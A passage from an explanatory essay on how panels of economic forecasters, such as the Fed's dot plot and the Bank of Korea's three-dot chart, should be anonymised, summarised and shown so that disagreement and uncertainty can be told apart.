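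Policymakers would have some good reasons to resist:

- A name gives each participant a bigger audience to perform for. If non-voters shaded unpublished forecasts to influence colleagues, they might shade named ones to influence markets too.
- People may stick to a forecast because they have put their name to it. Warsh already complains that policymakers sometimes treat forecasts as commitments and delay changing policy. A named dot would be harder to abandon.
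- A president who wanted lower rates would know exactly whom to attack.
- The track records would be hard to read. Suppose a participant forecasts 2 percent inflation on the assumption that rates will rise, rates stay put, and inflation reaches 3. She may have been right about the economy, but her record will show a miss of a full point.

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz point to 2021, when the Fed's inflation projections lagged behind actual inflation meeting after meeting. They say this failure is visible today only because the Fed published its projections. That is a strong reason to keep publishing them, but not much of a reason to name the forecasters, because the failure shows up in the medians.

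They have a better argument against Bernanke, who would make a forecast by the Fed's staff the main one and keep publishing the individual projections beside it. If the staff forecast is repeatedly wrong, no policymaker has to answer for it, except perhaps the chair, who oversees the staff. This supports holding individuals to account eventually, and releasing names after a delay would allow that while avoiding some of the pressure on policymakers when they submit their projections.

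### How small panels give people away

Leaving names off forecasts only partly hides who made them when the panel has nineteen members who regularly give speeches. In September 2025 the Fed's dot plot had one dot for the end of that year at 2.875 percent, three-quarters of a point below the next lowest. The Fed did not publish a name, but commentators quickly attributed the dot to Stephen Miran, who had just joined the Board of Governors and had cast the only vote for a bigger rate cut. A few days later he gave a speech arguing that the right interest rate was around 2.5 percent, far lower than his colleagues thought.

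Most guesses about who submitted which dot are less certain. The June 2026 chart had a single highest and a single lowest dot for the end of the year, and a participant who had recently called for several rate rises would be an obvious candidate for the highest. Readers can also use speeches to rule people out, and Warsh ruled himself out by saying he had submitted no dot. Each person they eliminate makes it easier to match the others to dots.

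Linking the forecasts would make participants much easier to identify. Five participants shared the dot at 4.125 percent in June, and nobody could tell them apart on the chart. If each dot came with forecasts for inflation, growth and unemployment to a tenth of a point, the five rows would probably all be different. If a participant then mentioned in an interview that they expected 2.9 percent inflation, readers might be able to pick out that person's row and see their other forecasts. With a lasting code, readers could also find that person's forecasts in every past and future release. So a publisher that adopts the linked table at once, without names, should tell panel members that readers will identify some of them.

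Readers can identify an anonymous forecaster more easily from written reasons than from numbers, because people have favourite subjects and turns of phrase. If a comment dwelt on drilling in west Texas, most readers would guess that the president of the Dallas Fed wrote it. A publisher can print the reasons without codes and in a different order from the numbers, or summarise them in its own words.

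Even in a larger survey, if a forecaster sends identical figures to an anonymous survey and to one that prints names, anyone can match the two, especially when the anonymous survey also thanks its contributors by name. Marinovic and colleagues suggested that researchers check how easily they could do this with the Philadelphia survey. A single match on several variables could link a name to a code and expose the forecaster's whole history. A publisher can reduce the risk by holding back the individual file for a few months or by rounding the figures, though rounding removes information that researchers want.

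### A rule of thumb

The choice depends mainly on how easily readers could guess who is who and on what forecasters stand to gain or lose from their answers. Forecasters have a large stake if they help decide the outcome, sell advice about it, or work for a company whose prospects depend on it. No study shows exactly how large a panel must be to keep readers from identifying its members, so the figure of 30 below is a judgement.

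| Panel | Little personal stake | Large personal stake |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 30, well known to readers | Names at once, if everyone agrees | Unlinked answers now, linked rows and names after a fixed delay |
| Larger, or little known to readers | Lasting codes at once | Lasting codes after a delay, with rounded figures |

A publisher can let forecasters choose to be named. Some want the credit, including several who publish their AI timelines under their own names. The publisher should then keep the anonymous answers unlinked, because each person who is named leaves fewer people who could have given them.

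The Fed belongs in the small, high-stakes group, and its present system already follows this rule, but the delays look longer than necessary. If the Fed released the linked rows after two years, outsiders could study how policymakers respond to the economy while many of them were still in office, and by then their old rate dots would have little effect on markets.

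## Choosing the number for the centre

Most people who hear about a Fed release hear one number for each variable. In June 2026 the number for the year-end interest rate was 3.8 percent. Other sensible rules for choosing it would have produced 3.6 or 3.9 percent from the same 18 dots.

### Five summaries of the June dots

The published median of 3.8 is 3.75 rounded to one decimal place. Any rate between the ninth dot, at 3.625, and the tenth, at 3.875, has nine dots on each side, and the Fed's rule is to take the average of the two. The resulting 3.75 is the boundary between two target ranges, not the midpoint of either.

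The mean is the total divided by the number of dots, 69 / 18 = 3.83. The Fed's central tendency, 3.625 to 4.125, is a *trimmed range* with a midpoint of 3.875. The mean of the twelve dots inside it, a *trimmed mean*, is 3.81. The most common answer is 3.625.

The table shows how each summary would respond to one extreme forecast, and to the dot that Warsh withheld.

| Summary (percent) | The 18 dots | Top dot two points higher | A 19th dot at 3.625 | A 19th dot at 3.875 |
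|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.625 | 3.875 |
| Mean | 3.83 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.84 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.81 | 3.81 | 3.80 | 3.82 |
| Trimmed range | 3.625–4.125 | 3.625–4.125 | 3.625–4.125 | 3.625–4.125 |
| Most common answer | 3.625 | 3.625 | 3.625 | 3.625 |

Warsh's dot would have moved the median up or down by an eighth of a point but would barely have changed the mean.

Statisticians often recommend the median because extreme answers do not move it, as the second column shows. But it can be the least stable of the five when the answers near the middle are far apart. If one participant had moved from 3.625 to 3.875 in June, the median would have risen by an eighth of a point and the mean by about a seventieth. The September 2026 median was much more stable. Yeni Şafak's *Fed signals another rate hike this year after raising rates* (2026) reported twelve dots at 4.125 percent,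 four at 4.375 and two at the new rate, 3.875. At least five of the 18 participants would have had to raise their dots for that median to rise.

The median is also harder for panel members to influence by exaggerating their forecasts. A participant at 4.125 who wanted a higher headline figure in June could have raised the mean by 0.11 points by answering 6.125, but the median would not have moved because 4.125 was already above it. The median can also include answers of "never", which can be ranked but not averaged.

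A trimmed range protects against up to three odd answers at either end, but it doesn't show readers the answers it leaves out, or how the remaining ones lie between its ends. Outliers don't affect the most common answer, but it depends on how the publisher groups the answers. The most common June answer was no change (eight dots) when grouped by rate, but a rise (nine dots) when grouped by direction.

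### Did the Fed project a rise?

Mortgage Professional America's *Fed projects one 2026 rate hike as Warsh skips dot plot submission* (2026) took the June median to mean one rise, although it also reported the split of nine, eight and one. In September, Reuters likewise wrote that officials in June had projected one quarter-point rise for 2026 and an equal cut for 2027.

Only three of the 18 participants wanted exactly one rise, while six wanted two or more and nine wanted no change or a cut. The median was halfway between no change and one rise, so reporting it as "one rise" meant rounding up. ActionForex's *Warsh's Debut as Fed Chair UShers in a Hawkish Hold* (2026) did better by writing that the median suggested the next move *could* be a rise, then reporting that nine participants expected no rise and six expected at least two.

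The headline also treated the median as the institution's view. The FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, September 2025* (2025) states that the projections are neither a committee plan nor a decision on future policy. The Fed raised rates in September, but Reuters reported that price pressures had grown since June, so the rate rise is weak evidence that the headline fairly described what participants thought in June.

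Some of the confusion comes from printing only one decimal place. The Fed's table would have shown a median of exactly one rise, 3.875, as 3.9, so 3.8 was a clue that the middle had fallen between two rates, but few readers would spot it. Rounding also distorts the path from year to year. The June medians for 2026 and 2027 appear as 3.8 and 3.6, but the unrounded values are 3.75 and 3.625, so the fall is an eighth of a point, half the cut that Reuters described. In September 2025 the printed medians also fell by 0.2, from 3.6 to 3.4, and Benzinga's *Fed Dot Plot Reveals Shallow Easing Path For 2026* (2025) concluded that the median participant did not clearly foresee even one full cut. The unrounded medians were 3.625 and 3.375, exactly one full cut apart. Printing three decimals would prevent both mistakes.

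### Panels with two peaks

In June 2025 the target range was 4.25 to 4.50 percent, and the Federal Reserve published these dots for the end of that year, beside the March counts from the same release:

| Cuts by the end of 2025 | Rate | March 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.375% | 4 | 7 |
| One | 4.125% | 4 | 2 |
| Two | 3.875% | 9 | 8 |
| Three | 3.625% | 2 | 2 |

By June the panel had two clear camps, with seven participants wanting no cuts and eight wanting two. The median was the tenth of 19 dots, at 3.875%. Counting up from the lowest, it was the last of the eight dots at that rate, so if one of those eight participants had wanted one cut instead of two, the median would have been 4.125%, a rate between the two camps that few participants supported. The mean, 4.06%, was already between the two camps.

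None of the Fed's summary figures for that year showed the split. In both months the median was 3.9, the central tendency 3.9 to 4.4 and the range 3.6 to 4.4. A reader of the table would have concluded that nothing had changed, although the number of participants wanting no cuts had nearly doubled.

A central number works worst when the panel splits evenly into two groups. Suppose ten economists forecast the price of oil during a war. Five expect a ceasefire and a price of $60 a barrel, and five expect the fighting to spread and a price of $120. The median is $90, which all ten think unlikely. Adding an eleventh economist to either group would move the median to that group's price. No average fixes this, so the publisher should give the two groups and their sizes, along with the assumption that divides them if the panel has written one down.

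### Medians that describe nobody

The middle forecast for inflation may come from one FOMC participant and the middle forecast for growth from another. The FRED Blog describes the June 2026 projections by reporting what "the median FOMC participant" projects for unemployment, inflation, growth and the interest rate, which suggests that one person holds all these views.

The medians may not even fit together. Growth in a country's total spending is roughly its real growth (growth after removing the effect of price rises) plus inflation. In this invented panel, every forecaster's numbers add up:

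| | Real growth | Inflation | Total spending growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| B | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| C | 4% | 2% | 6% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Mean | 2.33% | 2.33% | 4.67% |

The two component medians are 2 and 2, but the median total is 5. The means add up, because adding and averaging give the same result in either order, and this favours the mean when a publisher has to fill in a set of accounts. As with the medians, though, nobody on the panel forecast that combination of numbers.

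The median forecast can stay the same from one year to the next even when most participants want a change. Suppose one participant wants a rate of 3 percent this year and 4 percent next year, a second wants 4 and then 5, and a third wants 5 and then 3. The median is 4 percent in both years, which looks like a steady policy, yet two of the three want a rise of a full point. A publisher that wants to report the change should calculate each person's change and take the median of those, which here is a rise of one point. Outsiders can do this only if the publisher links each person's answers across years.

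### When the panel changes and its members do not

A median can also move because different people answered. For example, if five economists forecast inflation of 2.0, 2.2, 2.5, 3.0 and 3.1 percent, the median is 2.5 percent. If the two with the highest forecasts leave before the next survey, the median can fall to 2.3 percent even though the other three have each raised their forecast by 0.1 percentage points, to 2.1, 2.3 and 2.6 percent.

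In *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts by a Panel of Changing Composition* (2011), Engelberg, Manski and Williams studied the Philadelphia Fed's survey, whose members come and go. They argued that a change in the average from one quarter to the next can reflect a change in who responded as well as forecasters revising their views. Comparing the averages is safe only if the people who leave or skip a quarter are much like those who stay, and a publisher usually has no good reason to assume so. Forecasters who have just been badly wrong, for example, may be the most likely to stop responding. The publisher can avoid this problem by following the same people from one survey to the next, using its own records even if it doesn't release code numbers that identify them.

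Counting the dots can sometimes limit how much of a change in the median could be due to a change in participants. The Fed's median for the end of 2026 rose from 3.375 in March to 3.75 in June, as the number of dots fell from 19 to 18. The lowest March dot was at 2.625, and investingLive attributed it to Miran. Removing it from the March chart would have raised the mean from 3.35 to 3.39 but not changed the median. One or two new participants could not account for the nine dots that had appeared above 3.625 by June, so most of the shift must have come from people changing their forecasts.

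### Sampling error, and when there is none

If a publisher surveys 50 economists drawn at random from a list of 2,000, another draw would have given a somewhat different median. *Resampling*, which statisticians call the bootstrap, gives an idea of how different. Take nine answers:

2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6, **2.8**, 3.0, 3.1, 3.5, 4.0

A computer picks nine answers at random from this list, putting each one back before the next pick, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It records the median of the nine and repeats the process, say, 10,000 times. The original median of 2.8 comes up in about 27 percent of the repeats. The middle 95 percent of the medians run from 2.3 to 3.5, which the publisher can print as an approximate 95 percent interval. An interval based on nine people is almost useless, so a move in the median from 2.8 to 3.0 is weak grounds for a headline.

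The uncertainty around a median can be estimated without a computer. In a random sample of 25, the interval from the eighth-lowest answer to the eighth-highest will contain the population median about 96 percent of the time, whatever the distribution of the answers. The chance that it misses, about 4 percent, is the chance of getting fewer than eight heads or fewer than eight tails in 25 coin tosses.

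This sampling interval is different from the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which the New York Fed prints beside its medians. The percentiles show how much respondents differ, and the gap between them stays about the same however many people the survey reaches. The sampling interval narrows as the sample grows, roughly halving when the number of respondents quadruples.

Resampling makes no sense for the Fed's dots because the panel of 19 is the whole committee, not a random sample from a larger group of Fed policymakers. The only missing data is the absent member's dot, and a publisher can account for it by trying every answer that member might have given.

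Many expert surveys fall between a random sample and a complete committee. Duke University's panel of former Fed officials and staff is much smaller than the group it is drawn from, and its respondents chose to reply. Resampling their answers would show how much the median depends on a few individuals, but not whether people who ignored the invitation hold different views. The publisher should therefore also give the number of people it invited and the number who replied.

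A small sampling error also doesn't mean that the forecast is likely to be right. In the Federal Reserve's March 2026 projections, the median for inflation that year was 2.7 percent and the highest was 3.3 percent. Three months later the median was 3.6 percent. Resampling the March answers could not have produced that figure, because none of the 19 participants had projected anything so high.

### Should better forecasters count for more?

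A publisher with enough past results can give more weight to the most accurate forecasters, but it is hard to tell skill from luck. If two forecasters have unrelated errors, typically 1 point for one and 1.5 points for the other, giving the better forecaster 70 percent of the weight produces a combined forecast with a typical error of 0.83. Equal weights would give 0.90, so the improvement is about 8 percent. If both forecasters actually have typical errors of 1 point, the same 70/30 weights make the combined forecast about 8 percent worse than equal weights would, with a typical error of 0.76 instead of 0.71. In the first case, the weaker forecaster has about a one-in-five chance of having the better record after five forecasts each, if their errors follow a normal distribution.

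The evidence is mixed, much as this arithmetic would suggest. In their study of 530 experts, Cooke and colleagues weighted the experts by how well they had done on test questions from their own fields. The median of the performance-weighted combined distribution was 65 percent better than an equal-weight combination of the experts' medians. But the median of an equally weighted combined distribution was already 46 percent better, so most of the gain came from asking for distributions. In *Combining expert forecasts* (2013), Genre, Kenny, Meyler and colleagues tried a wide range of weighting schemes on the European Central Bank's survey, and few beat the simple average for growth and unemployment. The results for inflation were better, but after allowing for the number of schemes they had tried, they warned against assuming that the gains would last.

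Weights therefore suit panels that answer many questions with quick, clear results, but not the Fed's rate dots, because no later outcome can show whether a judgement of the appropriate rate was right. A publisher that uses weights should fix the formula before it sees the forecasts and also publish the equally weighted figure.

### What to print beside a median

The Fed already gives the number of submissions and the rule for the median in the notes under its table. Most readers never get that far, and the notes do not mention that the two middle dots differed. A fuller caption for the end of 2026 would have fitted in a few lines:

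> The median is 3.75 percent, halfway between the two middle answers, 3.625 and 3.875. Eighteen of 19 participants answered. Nine chose a rate above the current range, eight the current range and one a lower rate. The middle half of the answers runs from 3.625 to 4.125 percent. If one participant near the middle had answered a quarter of a point higher or lower, the median would have been 3.875 or 3.625.

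A survey based on a random sample should also report its sampling interval. Any panel that publishes regularly should also give the median change among people who answered in both rounds, and say how many people joined and left.

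## Separating disagreement from uncertainty

In the caption suggested for the June dots, the middle half of the answers ranges from 3.625 to 4.125 percent. That range measures disagreement, which can be small even when every panel member is unsure.

Suppose seven economists forecast next year's inflation while a war threatens the sea route that carries most of their country's oil. All seven think inflation will be 3 percent if the route stays open and 6 percent if it closes, and all put the chance of closure at 30 percent. If the publisher asks for the outcome they think most likely, everyone answers 3 percent. The chart will show seven dots at 3 percent, even though each economist sees a 30 percent chance that inflation will be three points higher.

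Dots can also bunch because the forecasters have read the same material, or because rounding to quarter points hides small differences. Conversely, forecasters who trust different models can be far apart even when each is quite sure of their answer. A publisher needs more than point forecasts to distinguish these cases.

### How the two add up

A publisher that has each forecaster's probability distribution can combine them into a *linear pool* by averaging the probabilities for each outcome. If three forecasters see a 10, a 20 and a 60 percent chance that inflation will exceed 4 percent, the combined chance is 30 percent. A linear pool is the distribution you would get by choosing a forecaster at random and then drawing an outcome from her probabilities. The New York Fed produces one whenever it publishes the average probability its respondents gave to each outcome.

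The usual measure of a distribution's width is its *variance*, the average squared distance of the outcomes from the mean. Its square root, the *standard deviation*, is in percentage points. Wallis (2005), in *Combining Density and Interval Forecasts*, used the fact that the variance of a linear pool is exactly the sum of individual uncertainty and disagreement.

Take a forecaster whose distribution has mean *m* and variance *v*. Let *M* be the mean of the pool, which is the average of all the forecasters' means. The distance from *M* to the outcome is

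outcome − *M* = (outcome − *m*) + (*m* − *M*)

and its square is

(outcome − *m*)² + (*m* − *M*)² + 2(*m* − *M*)(outcome − *m*).

Now average over the outcomes, using her probabilities. The first term becomes *v*, by the definition of variance. The second is a fixed number. The third becomes zero, because by her own probabilities the outcome is *m* on average. So her expected squared distance from *M* is *v* + (*m* − *M*)². Averaging that over all the forecasters, with equal weights, gives

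**variance of the pool = average individual variance + variance of the individual means.**

The first part is individual uncertainty and the second is disagreement. The identity holds for distributions of any shape, as long as the variance of the means is the sum of their squared distances from *M* divided by the number of forecasters, not by one less than that number.

Here are two invented panels forecasting inflation:

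| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Individual means | 3, 4 and 5 | 4, 4 and 4 |
| Standard deviation of each forecaster | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average individual variance | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Variance of the means | 0.67 | 0 |
| Variance of the pool | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Standard deviation of the pool | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The pools are almost equally wide, but disagreement makes up 73 percent of the variance in panel A and none of it in panel B. A dot plot would make panel B look certain and panel A look very uncertain, although each member of panel A is twice as sure of her forecast as anyone in panel B. Panel A's members could learn something by comparing their models, since they can't all be right, but panel B's members already agree and will probably have to wait for more data.

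### Averaging probabilities or averaging values

*Quantile averaging* is the main alternative to the linear pool. The publisher averages the values that forecasters give for each probability, rather than the probabilities they give to each value. If three forecasters see a 5 percent chance of inflation below 2.2, 3.2 and 4.2 percent respectively, the combined forecast has a 5 percent chance of inflation below 3.2 percent.

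If everyone in the two panels has a normal distribution, the 90 percent intervals of panel A's members are 2.18 to 3.82, 3.18 to 4.82 and 4.18 to 5.82. Quantile averaging averages the lower ends and, separately, the upper ends. For the linear pool, the publisher has to find the values that leave an average probability of 5 percent in each tail. The upper value is 5.52. The forecaster centred on 5 sees a 15 percent chance that the outcome will be higher than that, and the other two see almost none.

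| 90 percent interval | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2.48 to 5.52 | 2.36 to 5.64 |
| Quantile averaging | 3.18 to 4.82 | 2.36 to 5.64 |

The two methods give the same result for panel B because its members agree. For panel A, quantile averaging gives an interval little more than half as wide as the linear pool's and exactly as wide as each member's, so its width does not reflect their disagreement. If the linear pool is right, that interval has only a 54 percent chance of containing the outcome.

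Quantile averaging has done well in practice despite this. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that the two methods always give the same mean and that the quantile average never has the larger variance. They then tried both on growth and inflation forecasts from the Philadelphia Fed's survey. Quantile averaging did better where the linear pool was too wide, as expected, but also where the pool was too narrow. They attributed the second result to shape. In Panel A, the linear pool is nearly flat between 3 and 5 percent, while the quantile average keeps the single peak of the individual forecasts. A peaked forecast can score better than a flat one, even if it is too narrow, when outcomes fall near the peak often enough.

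A linear pool can be too wide, or less certain than the combined evidence justifies, because it ignores the fact that forecasters know different things. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and two forecasters look at independent evidence, each piece of which points the right way 80 percent of the time. Each forecaster says 80 percent or 20 percent, and each is *calibrated*, meaning that it rains on 80 percent of the days when she says 80. When both say 80, the average is also 80, but it rains on 94 percent of those days because two independent pieces of evidence point to rain.

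Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, proved this in general for events that either happen or don't. Any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and not sharp enough. They corrected this by moving the average towards 0 or 100 percent by an amount estimated from past results, and demonstrated the method on rain forecasts. The estimate requires many past results, so a panel that forecasts one-off events can't use this method.

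*Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool* (Knüppel and Krüger, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion for quantities such as inflation. The size of the problem follows from simple arithmetic. A panel's mean forecast is usually closer to the outcome than its members' forecasts are. The members' average squared error always equals the squared error of their mean forecast plus their disagreement, measured as the variance of their forecasts. So if members judge their own accuracy correctly, the expected squared error of the mean is the average variance they report minus disagreement. The linear pool's variance is that average plus disagreement, which is too large by twice the disagreement.

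If three forecasters have means of 3.5, 4 and 4.5, and each correctly judges their standard deviation to be 1, a forecast centred on the panel's mean should have a standard deviation of 0.91. Quantile averaging gives 1.00 and the linear pool gives 1.08, so both are too wide, the pool more so.

In Panel A, by contrast, the members' variance of 0.25 is smaller than their disagreement of 0.67, so subtracting the disagreement from the variance gives a negative number. Whatever inflation turns out to be, their average squared miss will be at least 0.67. This could be bad luck in one survey, but if the panel looks like this in survey after survey, its members must be overconfident, and the narrow interval from quantile averaging is unsafe. The pool's width would be right if their typical miss were about 1.26 points instead of the 0.5 they claim.

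So the disagreement term in the linear pool works as a crude correction for overconfidence, and it can correct too much or too little. A publisher with a long record should test both methods on it. Without one, I'd expect most readers to be better served by the linear pool, since a range that is too narrow usually does more harm than one that is too wide. The pool also keeps separate camps visible. In the earlier example of ten economists split between an oil price of $60 and one of $120, quantile averaging would produce a distribution centred on $90, between the two camps. (Forecasts of AI arrival dates raise the same choice on a larger scale, because the answers can be decades apart.)

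### Does disagreement track uncertainty?

Most panels give only point forecasts, so economists have often used the spread of those forecasts as a stand-in for uncertainty. This works only if forecasters disagree more when they are less sure, which researchers can check with the Philadelphia Fed's survey.

*Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1987) was the first to separate disagreement from uncertainty, using data from the early years of the survey, which began in 1968. The spread of the point forecasts was generally smaller than the average spread of the individual distributions, so anyone who used disagreement to measure uncertainty would have underestimated it. Disagreement and uncertainty moved together only modestly.

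In *Inflation Forecast Uncertainty*, Giordani and Söderlind (2003) fitted a normal distribution to each forecaster's probabilities in the survey from 1969 to 2001. The correlation between disagreement and average individual uncertainty about inflation was about 0.6, and the results for growth were similar. They concluded that disagreement was a better proxy for uncertainty than earlier work had suggested. But a correlation of 0.6 means that disagreement accounted for only about a third of the variation in uncertainty. They also found that forecasters underestimated how uncertain inflation was, so the measure of uncertainty used in the comparison was itself too low.

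*Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* (Lahiri and Sheng, 2010) explains why disagreement might work as a proxy for uncertainty at some times and fail at others. Each forecaster's error has an individual part and a part shared with everyone, caused by events that nobody on the panel foresaw. Disagreement reflects only the individual part, so uncertainty equals disagreement plus the variance that forecasters expect from future shared surprises. In calm periods that variance is small and steady, and disagreement and uncertainty rise and fall together. When large shocks become more likely, uncertainty can jump while disagreement hardly changes. The proxy also gets worse at longer horizons, which leave more time for shared surprises. Lahiri and Sheng found support for this in the Philadelphia survey. The jump in the Fed's median inflation forecast between March and June 2026 reflected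 such a surprise.

Robert Rich and Joseph Tracy have grown more sceptical of disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty with each new dataset. In *The Relationships among Expected Inflation, Disagreement, and Uncertainty* (2010), they applied Wallis's decomposition to the Philadelphia survey and found mixed support for the proxy. They found firmer evidence that forecasters disagreed more when they expected higher inflation. In *The Measurement and Behavior of Uncertainty* (2016), written with Abel and Song, they found a very weak relationship between uncertainty and disagreement for both growth and inflation in the European Central Bank's survey. Higher reported uncertainty did not coincide with larger forecast errors either, which is a reason to treat stated uncertainty with some caution too.

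Their *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement* (2021) followed individual forecasters in the European survey. Uncertainty was largely a personal trait, with some people always giving wider distributions than others. Disagreement depended much more on the period. The link between the two was negligible in both calm and volatile conditions, which is hard to reconcile with Lahiri and Sheng's explanation.

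Several differences between the studies probably contribute to the conflict:

- The American data include the 1970s and early 1980s, when inflation was high and erratic. A few years in which everything was large can produce a respectable correlation over the whole period. The European survey began only in 1999.
- Some measures of uncertainty contain disagreement. If a researcher uses the variance of the linear pool, part of its correlation with disagreement follows from the identity and says nothing about forecasters.
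- The Philadelphia survey's questionnaire changed. From late 1981 to 1991 its inflation intervals were two percentage points wide, and before and after that they were one. A forecaster who puts all her probability in one wide interval leaves the researcher guessing how sure she was.
- Averages for each quarter can mislead if uncertainty is a personal trait. When a habitually cautious forecaster leaves the panel, average uncertainty falls although nobody feels any surer.

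A publisher shouldn't label the spread of point forecasts "uncertainty", even on the most favourable of these results. A rise in disagreement may be a reason to suspect that uncertainty has risen, but a fall doesn't mean that uncertainty has fallen, because the panel may have come to overlook the same risks.

### The Bank of Korea's 21 dots

In February 2026 the Bank of Korea published a dot plot in which each forecaster can express a little uncertainty. The seven members of its Monetary Policy Board each place three dots to show where they think the interest rate should be in six months. A member may put all three at one rate, split them two and one, or use three different rates (Financial News, *Base Rate Likely to Stay on Hold Until August*, 2026). The bank thought one dot each from only seven people would give too little information. Inoue (2026), in *BOK WATCH*, described the format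 as a probabilistic way to show a baseline and the risks on either side of it.

The bond strategist 박 (2026), in *한은 점도표, 통화정책의 핵심 도구로 자리매김 예상*, a note for the brokerage Hana Securities, argued that having three dots also lets a member use one to signal that a change is possible, whereas most members with a single dot would probably place it at the current rate. He thought that under the bank's older system, in which the governor described the other six members' views aloud, February's message would have looked the same as January's, with one member open to a cut and five expecting no change.

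However, the bank prints all 21 dots together, without showing which three belong to the same person. Suppose the chart had 14 dots at 2.50 percent and 7 at 2.75. Two very different boards could have produced it:

| | Agreed but unsure | Split and confident |
|---|---|---|
| Members with all three dots at 2.50% | 0 | 4 |
| Members with two dots at 2.50% and one at 2.75% | 7 | 1 |
| Members with all three dots at 2.75% | 0 | 2 |
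| Total dots at 2.50% and 2.75% | 14 and 7 | 14 and 7 |
| Share of the variance due to disagreement | 0% | 86% |

One member has to fall partly in each camp, because neither 14 nor 7 is divisible by three. Six intermediate arrangements would also give the same chart.

A bond trader would want to know which of the two boards it was. On the first, all seven members lean the same way, but only weakly, so one bad inflation report might persuade them all to raise rates. On the second, four members are sure that 2.50 percent is right and have a majority, so it would take much stronger news to change their minds.

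The actual charts leave the split between disagreement and uncertainty almost as undetermined. The table shows the dots the bank released at each of its four quarterly rounds in 2026. The February counts are from Financial News, those for May from investingLive, those for August from Financial News' *Six of Seven Monetary Policy Board Members* (2026) and those for November from Korea JoongAng Daily's *BOK lifts rate to 3.25% as it sharply upgrades growth forecasts*. The last two columns are based on giving equal probability to each of a member's three dots. The final column shows the smallest and largest shares of the variance that could be disagreement, across every way of assigning three dots to each of the seven members.

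| Month | Rate after the meeting | Dots | Standard deviation of the dots | Possible share due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 2.50% | 4 at 2.25%, 16 at 2.50%, 1 at 2.75% | 0.12 | 13% to 71% |
| May | 2.50% | 2 at 2.50%, 7 at 2.75%, 10 at 3.00%, 2 at 3.25% | 0.20 | 4% to 90% |
| August | 3.00% | 5 at 3.00%, 10 at 3.25%, 6 at 3.50% | 0.18 | 3% to 94% |
| November | 3.25% | 6 at 3.25%, 8 at 3.50%, 7 at 3.75% | 0.20 | 2% to 95% |

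Market participants quoted by The Asia Business Daily worked out that February's four dots at 2.25 percent came from at least two members, because no member has more than three dots. At most four members placed them. 박 put the number at three by assuming that one member, Shin Sung-hwan, had placed two. An analyst quoted in Zawya's *S.Korea central bank holds rates, adopts dot-plot path signalling extended pause* (2026) thought the chart pointed to lower rates than expected because of those four dots, which may have come from only two members.

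Readers can easily mistake the number of dots for the number of people. investingLive concluded from the May chart that "19 of 21 board members" foresaw higher rates, but the board has seven members, who each placed three dots. The correct statement is in one way stronger, because only two dots were at the current rate and so every member must have put at least one dot above it. But 21 dots also make the panel's view look more robust than it is. The May median was 3.00 percent, and it would have fallen to 2.75 if one member had moved two dots from 3.00 to that level.

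When a reporter asked about the more even spread of the dots in the November chart, the governor, Shin Hyun-song, said the wider dispersion reflected greater uncertainty. On the same day, 홍 (2026), in *한은 점도표, 3.50% 무게⋯6개월 후 3.75% 가능성도*, instead took the chart and the vote as signs that board members disagreed about how far and how fast to raise rates.

The same dots could reflect either uncertainty or disagreement. Six members could each have placed one dot at 3.25, one at 3.50 and one at 3.75 percent, while the seventh placed two at 3.50 and one at 3.75. In that case the board was nearly unanimous but very unsure. Almost all of the spread was disagreement if instead two members placed all three of their dots at 3.25, two at 3.50 and two at 3.75, with the seventh member's dots unchanged. Shin sat through the discussion, so his account deserves some weight, but a governor might prefer his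 board to look unsure rather than divided.

The vote shows that the board did disagree to some extent, since two of the seven members opposed the November rise and wanted to stay at 3.00 percent. Yet none of the 21 dots was at 3.00, so both dissenters must have thought that a rate of at least 3.25 would be appropriate six months later. This suggests that they disagreed with the majority about timing, and Shin himself spoke of differences in tactics. The evidence is consistent with a board somewhere between the two extremes, but the dots can't show where.

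The dots also express probabilities only coarsely. A member who sees a 10 percent chance that a rise will be right has to show it as zero or as a third. If she uses her outer dots for risks, which seems to be their purpose, an unlikely rate gets as much weight as her baseline. Financial News' *The Future of Interest Rates on the Dot Plot* (2026) noted that outsiders can't tell which of the three dots a member considers most important. Choi Chang-ho, the head of the bank's monetary policy department, described each dot as the level the member judges most appropriate, which doesn't sound like a description of a risk. If some members mark risks and others mark preferences, the shares in the table above are only a rough guide. Asking each member to divide 100 percent among the possible rates would remove the ambiguity with little extra work.

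### Linking each member's dots

The most direct fix is to show each member's three dots in one colour, with a different colour for each member. Readers of the November chart could then have seen whether the colours were mixed together or stacked in separate columns, and could have calculated both terms of the identity. One of the eight market experts Financial News surveyed in August proposed this. The expert would reassign the colours every time so that nobody could follow a member from one quarter to the next, which would limit political pressure on individuals.

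Reshuffling the colours wouldn't hide members' identities within a single release. The Bank of Korea names the members who vote against a decision, and in November they were Hwang Geon-il and Lee Su-hyung. If two colours had been stacked entirely at 3.25 percent, most readers would have attributed them to those two, rightly or wrongly. With colours, a reader who correctly guesses whose dot one is also learns that member's other two. A member who expected this might keep all three dots close to the majority, and the chart would then show less about uncertainty than it does now.

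박 suggested going further, by printing each member's dots beside that member's anonymous opinion in the minutes. Outsiders could then see the reasons for an unusual dot, and perhaps how the member would respond to news. But written reasons easily reveal who wrote them, so on a board of seven this would come close to publishing names. It would be more acceptable after a delay of a year or two.

The bank could fix most of the problem without linking the dots, by adding a line under the chart that gives the number of members who used one, two or three rates. In the example with 14 dots at one rate and 7 at another, the line would read "seven members used two rates" for the board that agreed, and "six members used one rate and one used two" for the board that was split. Readers could sometimes work out the individual sets of dots from this line, as they could for the split board, and might then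 make the same guesses about dissenters. If the bank thought that risk too great, it could print only the average individual standard deviation and the standard deviation of the members' means.

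## Drawing the chart so that readers understand it

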